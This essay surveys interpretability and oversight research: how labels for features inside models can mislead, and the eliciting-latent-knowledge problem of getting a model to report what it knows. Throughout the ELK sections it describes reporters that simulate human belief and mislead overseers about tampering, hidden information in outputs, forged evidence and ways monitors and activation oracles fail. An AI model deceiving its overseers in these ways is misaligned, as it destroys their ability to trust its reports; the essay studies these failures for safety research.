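In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who try to do what ants want, as the ants understand it. The ants stand for people, and the humans stand for an AI system far more intelligent than people. In one scenario, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless against a fungus. The ants and humans share enough concepts to meet Davidson's requirement, but the ants lack the concept they most need, that of infectious disease.

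In another scenario, the humans are allowed to act on what they know, but only in ways the ants recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, which helps for a while even though the ants don't know the reason. They can't use an antifungal treatment because no ant could understand it, and many colonies eventually collapse. A rule that an AI system may take only actions people understand could cause similar harm.

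Conitzer also describes humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. They breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and kill them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten many of the ants. An ant that judged each killing separately would probably approve, because each one fits the description "defending the colony". The ants have no concept of a farm, so they could not discover that the humans were also breeding and releasing the anteaters.

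These stories show what partial failure could look like, but they don't show that people are in the ants' position. Conitzer stipulates that ants cannot understand disease, whereas people have language, writing and instruments that extend what they can understand. Conitzer finds it somewhat plausible that these would let people keep up with AI, but sees no basis for confidence. One reason for doubt is that people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its development. However, physicists can use quantum theory to make very accurate predictions, much as biologists can make predictions about colours they cannot see.

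### Which versions of premise 4 hold

Premise 4 is false if it means that features based on regularities humans can't perceive have no description at all, at least when the weights are available. If it means that no familiar word fits such a feature on all inputs, it is almost certainly true of standard image classifiers, because they accept some static.

A familiar word can often predict a feature's behaviour well enough on ordinary inputs. Whether it still does so under interventions depends on the feature, so overseers have to test it. A truth probe that got negated sentences backwards, for example, would have failed such a test.

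The premise remains unproven if it means that people could never learn the concept. People might learn some of these concepts through practice or by inventing new words for them. But concept-level oversight can fail even if people could learn every concept, because an overseer may not have time to learn the ones that matter.

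## Human labels for features found inside models

Overseers who don't have time to study every feature in a model usually rely on short labels. A label such as "rootkit/backdoor" translates a feature into just a few words, and its author has normally seen only a small sample of the inputs that activate the feature.

### How a feature gets its label

A feature can be an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of directions or a single neuron, which is a unit inside the model that outputs one number for each word or piece of a word. To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, record the feature's value at every word, and collect the passages where it was highest. A person or a language model reads these passages and proposes a description, such as "Colorado" for passages about Denver, Aspen and the Rocky Mountains.

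The next step is to score the description on new passages. In a detection test, a judge reads the description and decides whether the feature will be active in each passage. In a simulation test, the judge predicts the feature's value at every word.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used both tests on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. With these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For the simulation test, the researchers removed a neuron, which made Qwen's predictions worse, and then put back the values the judge predicted. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

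These are good scores, but random text is an easy comparison. A judge who knows only the word "Colorado" can tell that a soup recipe doesn't match. Passages about Utah would better test whether the neuron responds to Colorado or to the American West in general.

A plausible description is also weak evidence by itself. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders, like saliency maps, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a feature labeled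 "Colorado", these might include "the American West" and "place names".

### How a hidden cue can get a visible cue's name

The describer mainly sees a feature's strongest activations, and the weaker ones can look different. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. Looking at strong activations first is still sensible, because Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect in the top and bottom 3% of their range.

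A feature that looks like a jumble may be a single concept that the describer lacks. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, imagines a unit that tracks entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Someone without that concept would see the unit respond both to heat and to two gases mixing, and would conclude that it had two unrelated functions.

The most serious problem for premise 4 arises when a cue that people cannot see usually appears with one they can. Suppose a wildlife charity has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of them taken at night. Nearly all the night photographs come from one type of camera, whose sensor leaves a pattern too faint for anyone to notice. An image model has a feature that responds only to this pattern.

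| | Faint pattern (feature active) | No pattern (feature inactive) |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 950 | 50 |
| Day | 45 | 8,955 |

The feature is active in 995 photographs, and 950 of these show night scenes. Someone who looks at twenty of the 995 will see about nineteen night scenes and will probably call the feature "night". This label is correct for the 950 night scenes where the feature is active and the 8,955 other scenes where it is inactive, a total of 9,905 photographs, or 99%. In a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive photographs, the label would score about 97%.

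If an experimenter now collects 100 photographs for each cell of the table, night and the pattern are no longer correlated. The label is right about the 200 photographs that show night scenes with the pattern or day scenes without it, and wrong about the other 200, which is no better than guessing.

### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" is the best-known label that may overstate what a feature represents. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. They then trained a simple classifier to sort reviews into positive and negative from the model's 4,096 units, with a penalty for using many units. The classifier relied heavily on one unit, which alone gave 92.30% accuracy on film reviews, compared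 with 92.88% for all 4,096.

They also tested the unit by fixing its value while the model was writing. The model wrote favourable reviews when the value was 1 and unfavourable ones when it was −1, though the unfavourable reviews sometimes included a favourable sentence. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the result, described the neuron as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal" and credited the model with "discovering the concept of sentiment".

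The first of these claims was wrong. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on a set of shorter reviews it rose slightly. They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 random units, and most of these did better on the shorter reviews than the sentiment neuron alone.

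Both sets of figures can be right because the other units duplicate the neuron's information. Similarly, a second thermometer in a room adds little to the first, but it still gives the temperature if the first is lost. Radford and colleagues had shown that the other units added little to the neuron, and inferred that those units contained little information themselves. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier, not from the language model, so the intervention by Radford and colleagues remains good evidence that the language model uses the neuron when it generates text.

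"Sentiment" may not be the right name for the neuron. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment, and they suspect that the model concentrates on the last few sentences of a long document. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each short review, which reduced the accuracy of a classifier using all the units from 91.76% to 52.17%. When they used each unit's average over the whole review instead of its final value, accuracy stayed at about 89%. This test does not isolate the sentiment neuron, but it shows how much the last word can affect the final values that Radford and colleagues relied on.

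The model also did worse on text unlike product reviews. Radford and colleagues note that business reviews often discuss hospitality and atmosphere, which rarely come up in product reviews. "Recent approval in something like a product review" would probably be a more accurate label than "sentiment". This case shows that a label can be too broad even when people can see all the relevant cues. Hewitt and colleagues attribute this kind of mislabeling partly to confirmation bias, because researchers want to find humanlike concepts in networks.

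### How many neurons have a clear job

Early attempts to describe neurons in language models went badly. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and turned to sparse autoencoders to separate them. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) supported that choice, finding autoencoder features more interpretable than neurons even when it scored each feature and neuron individually.

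Cammarata now thinks the pessimism about neurons was mostly a mistake, caused by weak tools and older network designs. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks much of what looks like a jumble is a neuron's original function extended to new cases. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

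Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They used the J-lens, which Elie explains in *J-space, open models*. It nudges the numbers at one layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages over many texts to show which words the nudge makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

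This helps overseers, because a neuron with one function is much easier to describe than one with several unrelated functions. It is less relevant to cues that people can't perceive. The feature in the wildlife photographs has only one function, so it would count as clean even though its label is wrong. The J-lens also describes a neuron's effect in words from the model's vocabulary, so it is best at finding effects that a word can name. Finally, the main evidence comes from language models, where people can read the entire input. The most likely hidden cues there are aggregate patterns, such as slightly too many sevens.

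After ordinary improvements to the design of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. But a network computes its answer from its last layer, so if a faint pattern can make such a network call a panda a gibbon, the pattern must be changing neurons that have clear labels. A neuron can respond to gibbons in every natural photograph and also to a non-robust feature that people cannot see.

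The number of neurons is a practical difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their loss, or average prediction error, from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, an overseer would face more than 8,000 unexplained neurons for every token. The inneratom-ai group plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure with a labelling study.

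### What the labels leave out

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation imperfectly, and its labels cannot describe whatever it fails to rebuild. One can measure the loss by putting the rebuilt activation back into the model. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that doing this at a single layer, with the best autoencoders of the time, usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Later autoencoders may do better, but the estimate shows that a set of sensible labels can omit much of what the model uses.

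Some of the missing part can be predicted from the activation. If an autoencoder rebuilt the activation (4, 2, 5) as (4, 2, 4), the error would be (0, 0, 1). If the error were always a fifth of the third number, a simple linear formula could predict it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error into the part that such a formula can predict and the part that it can't. Removing either part harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. New autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part rebuilt it less well and found less interpretable features in it.

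The study suggests that the unpredictable part may contain fewer features that the autoencoder has yet to learn, although this pattern could also mean that the part contains concepts people lack.

Working directly with neurons avoids the autoencoder's error, and autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons anyway, according to Africa's summary of Cammarata's essay (*David Africa's Shortform*, 2026). But working with neurons also leaves something out. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai objects that they did not touch one group of neurons that is always on. Counting that group, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

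A small rise in average loss can also hide the removal of a rare ability. If a model's average loss is 2.0 per token, the 2.9% rise is 0.058. Suppose the model has an ability that matters for one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average rises by only 0.0005, so the model could lack more than a hundred such abilities before its average loss rose by 2.9%. An overseer looking for rare sabotage would need to check the weak activations separately.

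### Features in biological models

People have almost no intuition about the protein and DNA sequences that some models are trained on, so a person labeling a feature learns little from reading the sequences that activate it most strongly. Researchers can instead compare the feature with existing laboratory findings. Suppose a feature is active at 100 sites in a set of proteins, and biologists know that 90 of those sites bind zinc. The other ten may be the model's mistakes or undiscovered binding sites, and laboratory tests can determine which.

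Unlabelled features may also lead to discoveries in biology. In January 2026, Goodfire published a study by Wang and colleagues that used interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease, so researchers can test, without relying on the model, whether it predicts the disease in new patients. A feature without a name today may get one once someone knows what to measure, as happened with ultraviolet.

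Matching a feature to a database can still give it the wrong name. If zinc-binding sites usually sit next to some other sequence, the feature may respond to that sequence instead, just as the feature in the photographs responded to the camera. To tell which one the feature responds to, a biologist would have to change one sequence while keeping the other.

### Testing a label

A researcher can show that the label "night" is wrong by changing only the property it describes, even without knowing about the camera's faint pattern. If the label were right, darkening 100 daytime photographs would activate the feature in nearly all of them. In the example, the feature would stay inactive in about 99. The researcher would then know not to trust the label, though they would not yet know what the feature responds to. Darkened photographs may lack other signs of night, such as headlights, so photographing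 the same scenes after dark with a different camera would be a better test.

New inputs can also show that a label is too narrow. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a neuron that researchers had labeled as a horse racing neuron. When they tested it on new contexts they had written, it responded to racing in general.

Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions of neurons to write text that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence for a label than a high detection score, because text written to fit a description contains the named cue by design, but would only by chance contain an unnamed cue that tends to accompany it in other text.

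Researchers can find other errors only by looking at what a feature does to the output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John. Someone who saw only those inputs might think the neuron wrongly groups hacking with scripture. A researcher can test the better label, that the neuron promotes "John", by switching the neuron off and seeing whether the word becomes less likely.

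Another way to test labels is to use them in a practical task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The trained classifiers may use cues that the descriptions miss, or may just combine more information.

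The same study compared each neuron in a retrained model with its counterpart in the original, including in cases of subliminal learning. The comparison can show where training changed a model before anyone has named the change, so it is a partial exception to premise 3. An auditor still needs a description to say what the new behaviour is.

Finally, a label should be tested on data unlike the text that produced it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests using gibberish, strange tokens known to disrupt models, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A neuron labelled "harmful request" adds little when someone openly asks how to build a bomb.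 It would be far more useful if it also responded when a jailbreak disguised the request as a poem, and an overseer can find out whether it does only by testing it on such jailbreaks.

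## Eliciting latent knowledge when people cannot see what the model sees

An overseer can test the label "night" because people can tell which photographs show night scenes. But often nobody can check the fact that matters, such as whether a program contains a flaw that every reviewer would miss. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report the information it has about such facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They were looking for a solution that would work regardless of how a model functions internally.

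### The SmartVault

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system controls it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

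A video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has left a fake on the pedestal or put a picture in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly in the last two cases, the predictor has to take the fake or the picture into account, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but two of their main signs of it are that a feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that the model does better at its task as a result.

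The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on situations they fully understand and hope that it also answers truthfully about situations they don't.

### Two reporters with the same training record

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues model both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow means that one variable depends on another. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate probabilities for the others. The predictor uses the first part of the video and the actions to infer everything else, including the rest of the video. The person uses the whole video and the actions to infer what happened in the vault.

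The predictor's net and the person's net can have different variables. In one example, the predictor has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is what is there. The person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Suppose the vault spans 0 to 10 metres in x and y and 0 to 4 metres in z. If the predictor has "diamond" at (5, 5, 1), the right translation is "inside the vault". If it has "glass" at (5, 5, 1) and "diamond" at (300, 40, 1), inside a bag that a robber is carrying, the right translation is "in a robber's pack".

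A reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the person's in this way to answer questions is a direct translator. A human simulator instead uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Suppose a person thinks that the chance of a theft is 1%, and that a thief would fool the camera 1% of the time. If the diamond is safe, the video always shows it. When the video shows a diamond, the person's probability that it is still there is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01), or about 99.99%. The human simulator therefore answers "yes", even if the predictor represents glass at (5, 5, 1).

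| What happens | Can people tell from the video? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a badly creased picture | Yes | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only about the perfect fake, the one situation that people cannot label correctly. More examples of the other situations would not help distinguish the reporters, because both already answer correctly in all of them.

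Mistakes in the labels can make the problem worse by leading training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If 5 of 1,000 training examples contain a fake that fooled the labeller, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 995.

### Attempts to favour the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues proposed a series of training methods and tried to invent a situation that would defeat each one. One method adds examples in which someone secretly tampers with the vault and can therefore label the result correctly, even if it would fool everyone else. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get these examples wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks for every known trick would get them right. That reporter would still miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors no human knows.

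Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor. But translation can also become complicated. It is harder to count the people in a room from a list of molecules than from a list of solid objects, and harder still from a list of atoms. With a large enough predictor, simulating a person could be simpler than translating.

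The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for new ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but it also describes counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

In one of the proposals, a robber steals the diamond after putting up a screen that shows the camera a picture of it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video and nobody watching could notice. What happens in the vault is almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator's answers should be too. But the human simulator's answer suddenly changes from "stolen" to "safe" when people can no longer see the screen go up.

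The proposal was to penalise reporters for such jumps. The Alignment Research Center objected that a small change inside the predictor might represent a large change in the world, just as adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. The idea may work better as a test. An overseer who staged all ten attempts would know the right answers and could check whether the reporter's answers change at the limit of human vision. If they do, that would be strong evidence that the reporter is a human simulator. If they don't, the reporter could still be imitating a better-equipped observer.

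### What people might be missing

An ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables that a person or model uses to represent the world. Ontology identification is the part of ELK that involves finding how the predictor's variables correspond to a person's. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They worried more about messy differences that have no short explanation than about tidy ones, such as atoms versus solid objects.

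Perceptual mismatch adds to the problem even though the person and the predictor receive the same video. Suppose a robber replaces the camera's signal with a loop of old footage, in which the faint random noise repeats exactly. The predictor could use the repetition to predict the next frame, while a person would see an ordinary picture of a diamond. People could then label fewer situations correctly, and the two reporters would disagree in more situations.

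The search for good plans could make this worse. The reporter might apply "diamond" to some strange inputs, as an image classifier applies "cat" to some static. A system that searches for plans for which the reporter outputs "yes" may then find one that produces such an input, even if no part of the system aims to deceive anyone.

With the looped footage, people are missing only the evidence. "The diamond is gone" is an ordinary human statement, so a direct translator could report it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a drone sends its operator video and laser measurements of its surroundings. The operator receives all the measurements but cannot interpret them, so the drone may have a much better idea of the size and distance of nearby objects. ELK was meant to solve cases like this.

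In other cases, people lack the concept. Christiano and colleagues imagine that tiny machines in Bob's brain affect his neurons, and that he says "7" when someone asks him for a random number. They would accept "chance" as an explanation because the person asking has no concept of such machines, just as they would for details of brain chemistry that nobody understands. But if a machine made Bob say that Paris is the capital of France, it would be plainly wrong to report that he said so because he learned it at school. The narrow form of ELK they study does not require the reporter to explain unfamiliar things, but it does require correct answers about familiar things affected by the unfamiliar ones. For example, the reporter need not explain the attack on the transistors, but it must report that the diamond is gone.

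People can also have a concept that does not correspond neatly to the model's variables. If a correspondence exists but is complicated, finding it is the problem of ontology identification, which ELK covers. The theorem on natural latents would not guarantee a correspondence for the looped footage, because the person and the model would make different predictions about it. Even where the right correspondence exists, many wrong ones may also fit the labelled examples.

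Sometimes nothing in the model exactly matches a human concept, because the concept is vague or mistaken. Suppose a model represents flu viruses, but its overseers think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten people catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, since something real caused the pattern that the overseers call miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill, they would like it to say that miasma was absent. But they would not reject a training method for failing on this example, because the concept of miasma is too imprecise for an answer to be clearly wrong.

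Even an everyday concept can be ambiguous in this way. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post about ELK, points out that a model trained to predict people needs to represent the test they use to decide whether something is a tree. A good enough fake can pass that test. The model has less use for a concept of what is really a tree, and people might never agree on one, no matter how much biology they studied. Asking for "an actual tree" doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has to interpret those words. ELK therefore covers clear trees and convincing fakes, but not exactly where the concept ends.

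### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem about the choice between the two reporters. They represent the world as a network of causes and effects that includes the model's answer and reward. A model is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. An evaluator gives the model a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess, and 0 otherwise. The model is robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each.

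The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable models, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it might produce any of them. Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator, which says what the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest model.

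The proof compares two goals that a model could end up with. If D is the model's answer, E is the evaluator's guess and Y is the fact in question, the goals are

U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the model observes, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers are best for both goals. A model that optimizes Ũ everywhere therefore earns the highest possible reward in training, and a training method that favors neither goal may produce it. When a perfect fake fools the evaluator, this model reports that the diamond is there while assigning that a low probability. Goodman's example of "green" and "grue" has the same structure.

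A companion theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes a model can learn to predict. Under some technical conditions, every robustly capable model is then an evaluation simulator. The five mislabelled fakes above favoured the human simulator for the same reason. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect.

The word "impossibility" overstates the main theorem, which proves that training may produce a dishonest model but not how likely that is. Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as covering any training that "depends only on agent behaviour", but their proof relies on indifference, which is a different condition. Real training often favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, as it did in the experiments with shifted labels. Training based only on a model's answers might therefore favour honest models, although nobody has shown that it does. A method that also examined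 activations could be designed to favour them, and the theorem does not rule that out.

The theorem also assumes that the model and the developers use the same variables, so it leaves out ontology mismatch. This makes the result more troubling, because the problem can arise from evidence that people cannot interpret alone, even if every concept in the model has an exact human counterpart.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This lets developers ask for answers that meet a standard they cannot check themselves. But the model must extrapolate to an evaluator it never encountered in training, and it could do so incorrectly.

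### Models trained to give wrong answers

Experiments can test whether a model's activations reveal the truth when its answers don't. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model should label 23 + 41 = 74 true when the prompt contains "Bob" and false when it contains "Alice". They trained eight language models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

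They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, which stand for the ones people can check, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success by the share of a gap that a probe recovered:

(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions. On average, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best type of probe scored 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89% of it. So the activations still contained much of the truth when the model's output was wrong. But probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers, so an overseer who chose the wrong layer could end up with a probe that predicts the model's output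 instead of the truth.

Another approach is to flag cases in which the activations look unusual, without trying to work out the truth. The detector measures how far a new activation is from the average for trusted examples, relative to how much those examples vary. If a number averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. This approach should appeal to anyone worried about alien concepts, since nobody has to name what the detector flags. Mallen and colleagues built detectors that distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95.

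However, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly reacting to the absence of the word "Alice". They used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names that had not appeared in the trusted examples. With this change, a standard detector on Mistral 7B improved on only one task and did much worse on many. The best method had an average AUC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked well on every model and task. The best method also had access to unlabelled test examples, which an overseer would not have when a new kind of failure first appeared.

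These experiments are easier than the SmartVault because the researchers trained each model to give Alice's correct answers as well as Bob's wrong ones, so the model always had a use for the correct answer. The cue was also a name that anyone could read, and people could state the hidden fact.

### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) builds a version of the SmartVault in code. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and short pieces of code play a robber and a protector. Three checks then measure the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. The protector has altered the vault to pass the other two checks, so all three indicate a diamond that is no longer there.

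The researchers trained a model to predict the results of the checks, using 5,000 trusted programs, in which the checks were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three checks passed although the diamond was gone. The task was to distinguish these programs from those where the diamond was safe, without correct labels for the untrusted programs. Four techniques did better than simple baselines.

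One technique trains a probe on cases where the checks disagree. If two checks indicate a diamond and the third does not, an attempt at tampering has probably failed, and the probe may learn to recognise successful tampering too. This worked best on a set of stories in which an AI system has to make a profit and sometimes forges the evidence. Even there, it was far from perfect, while a probe trained on correct labels was close to perfect. For wrong programs that pass all their tests, no technique did much to close the gap with training on correct labels.

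A way of tampering that always fooled every check would leave no disagreements to learn from. Perceptual mismatch makes this more likely if all the checks rely on what people can see, since they would all miss the same things. Learning from trusted examples can also mislead. In the stories, some probes trained this way tended to score forged successes above real ones.

### Asking about activations in plain language

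An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by training a copy of the model under study. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each of these the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

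h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula first rescales v to the length of h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 10), the rescaled v is (0, 5) and h′ is (3, 9).

The training data had about a million examples. Some questions were about instructions the model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. The rest asked for the words before or after a passage.

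The researchers also tested the oracle on models that withheld information. Twenty of these gave hints about a secret word but never output the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. With a model that followed hidden coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that needs no activations, in which the model continues a text that begins with words such as "The secret is".

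An activation oracle could have the same fault as the SmartVault's reporter, because it learns from questions that people can already answer. It might reconstruct the text that the model was reading and then answer as a human reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) notes that this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate, and that current oracles also give vague or made-up answers. The paper's changes to training improved the oracles' abilities only marginally. Oracles have recovered the secret words even though the prompts did not contain them, which is some evidence that they do more than reconstruct text.

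An overseer may not be able to tell when an oracle is wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the uncertainty in an oracle's activations does not show up in its stated confidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training.

The wording of a question can also hide a mismatch. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". It presents the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours the one it read last, and in some versions requires the oracle to answer with one of the two words. A forced choice cannot reveal that the model distinguishes a third kind of situation. An open question might, but an oracle trained on human descriptions would probably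 answer with the nearest human term.

Some methods do not depend on answers that people have approved. A popular proposal in the ELK contest was to reward a reporter if a second model could work out the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a passage of English and back again, work similarly. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample to the contest proposal was that the reporter could hide information in its phrasing or in answers that nobody can check. Subliminal learning makes this worry more realistic by showing that a model's output can carry information that readers do not notice. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows. That persona can use the model's internal states directly, but developers would still need to know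 that its training rewarded honesty and not merely convincing answers.

### Whether narrow questions are enough

Overseers might reply that they only need to know whether people will be safe and whether the camera is working, and don't need to understand a model's strangest concepts. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answers to such narrow questions would be enough to use powerful AI safely. If people stay safe and free to learn, they can leave the harder questions to their future selves. If it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

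This reply works well against Conitzer's stories about ants. An ant cannot understand a fungal disease, but it could ask how many of the colony will be alive next month. Asking how many ants the anteaters will eat would expose the humans who breed anteaters to kill the ants.

Narrow questions can also avoid some vague concepts. If an AI system builds a strawberry atom by atom, there may be no definite answer to whether it is a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking where it came from instead. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI system did anything unusual. The artificial strawberry has no such history, and a reporter could report this without deciding what counts as a strawberry.

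The reply is weaker when a harm consists of many events that each look unremarkable. Suppose 10,000 people each choose between two options they like equally, and tiny machines raise the share who choose the first from 50% to 52%. Chance is an acceptable explanation of any one choice, but it would normally move the share by only about half a percentage point, so 52% is four standard deviations above the expected 50%. An overseer could discover this by asking about the total, but would need some reason to ask.

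A more serious problem is that a narrow question does not make the reporter honest. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is about a familiar object in a familiar place, yet the human simulator gets it wrong. Narrow questions remove much of the difficulty caused by missing concepts, but they do not supply missing evidence.

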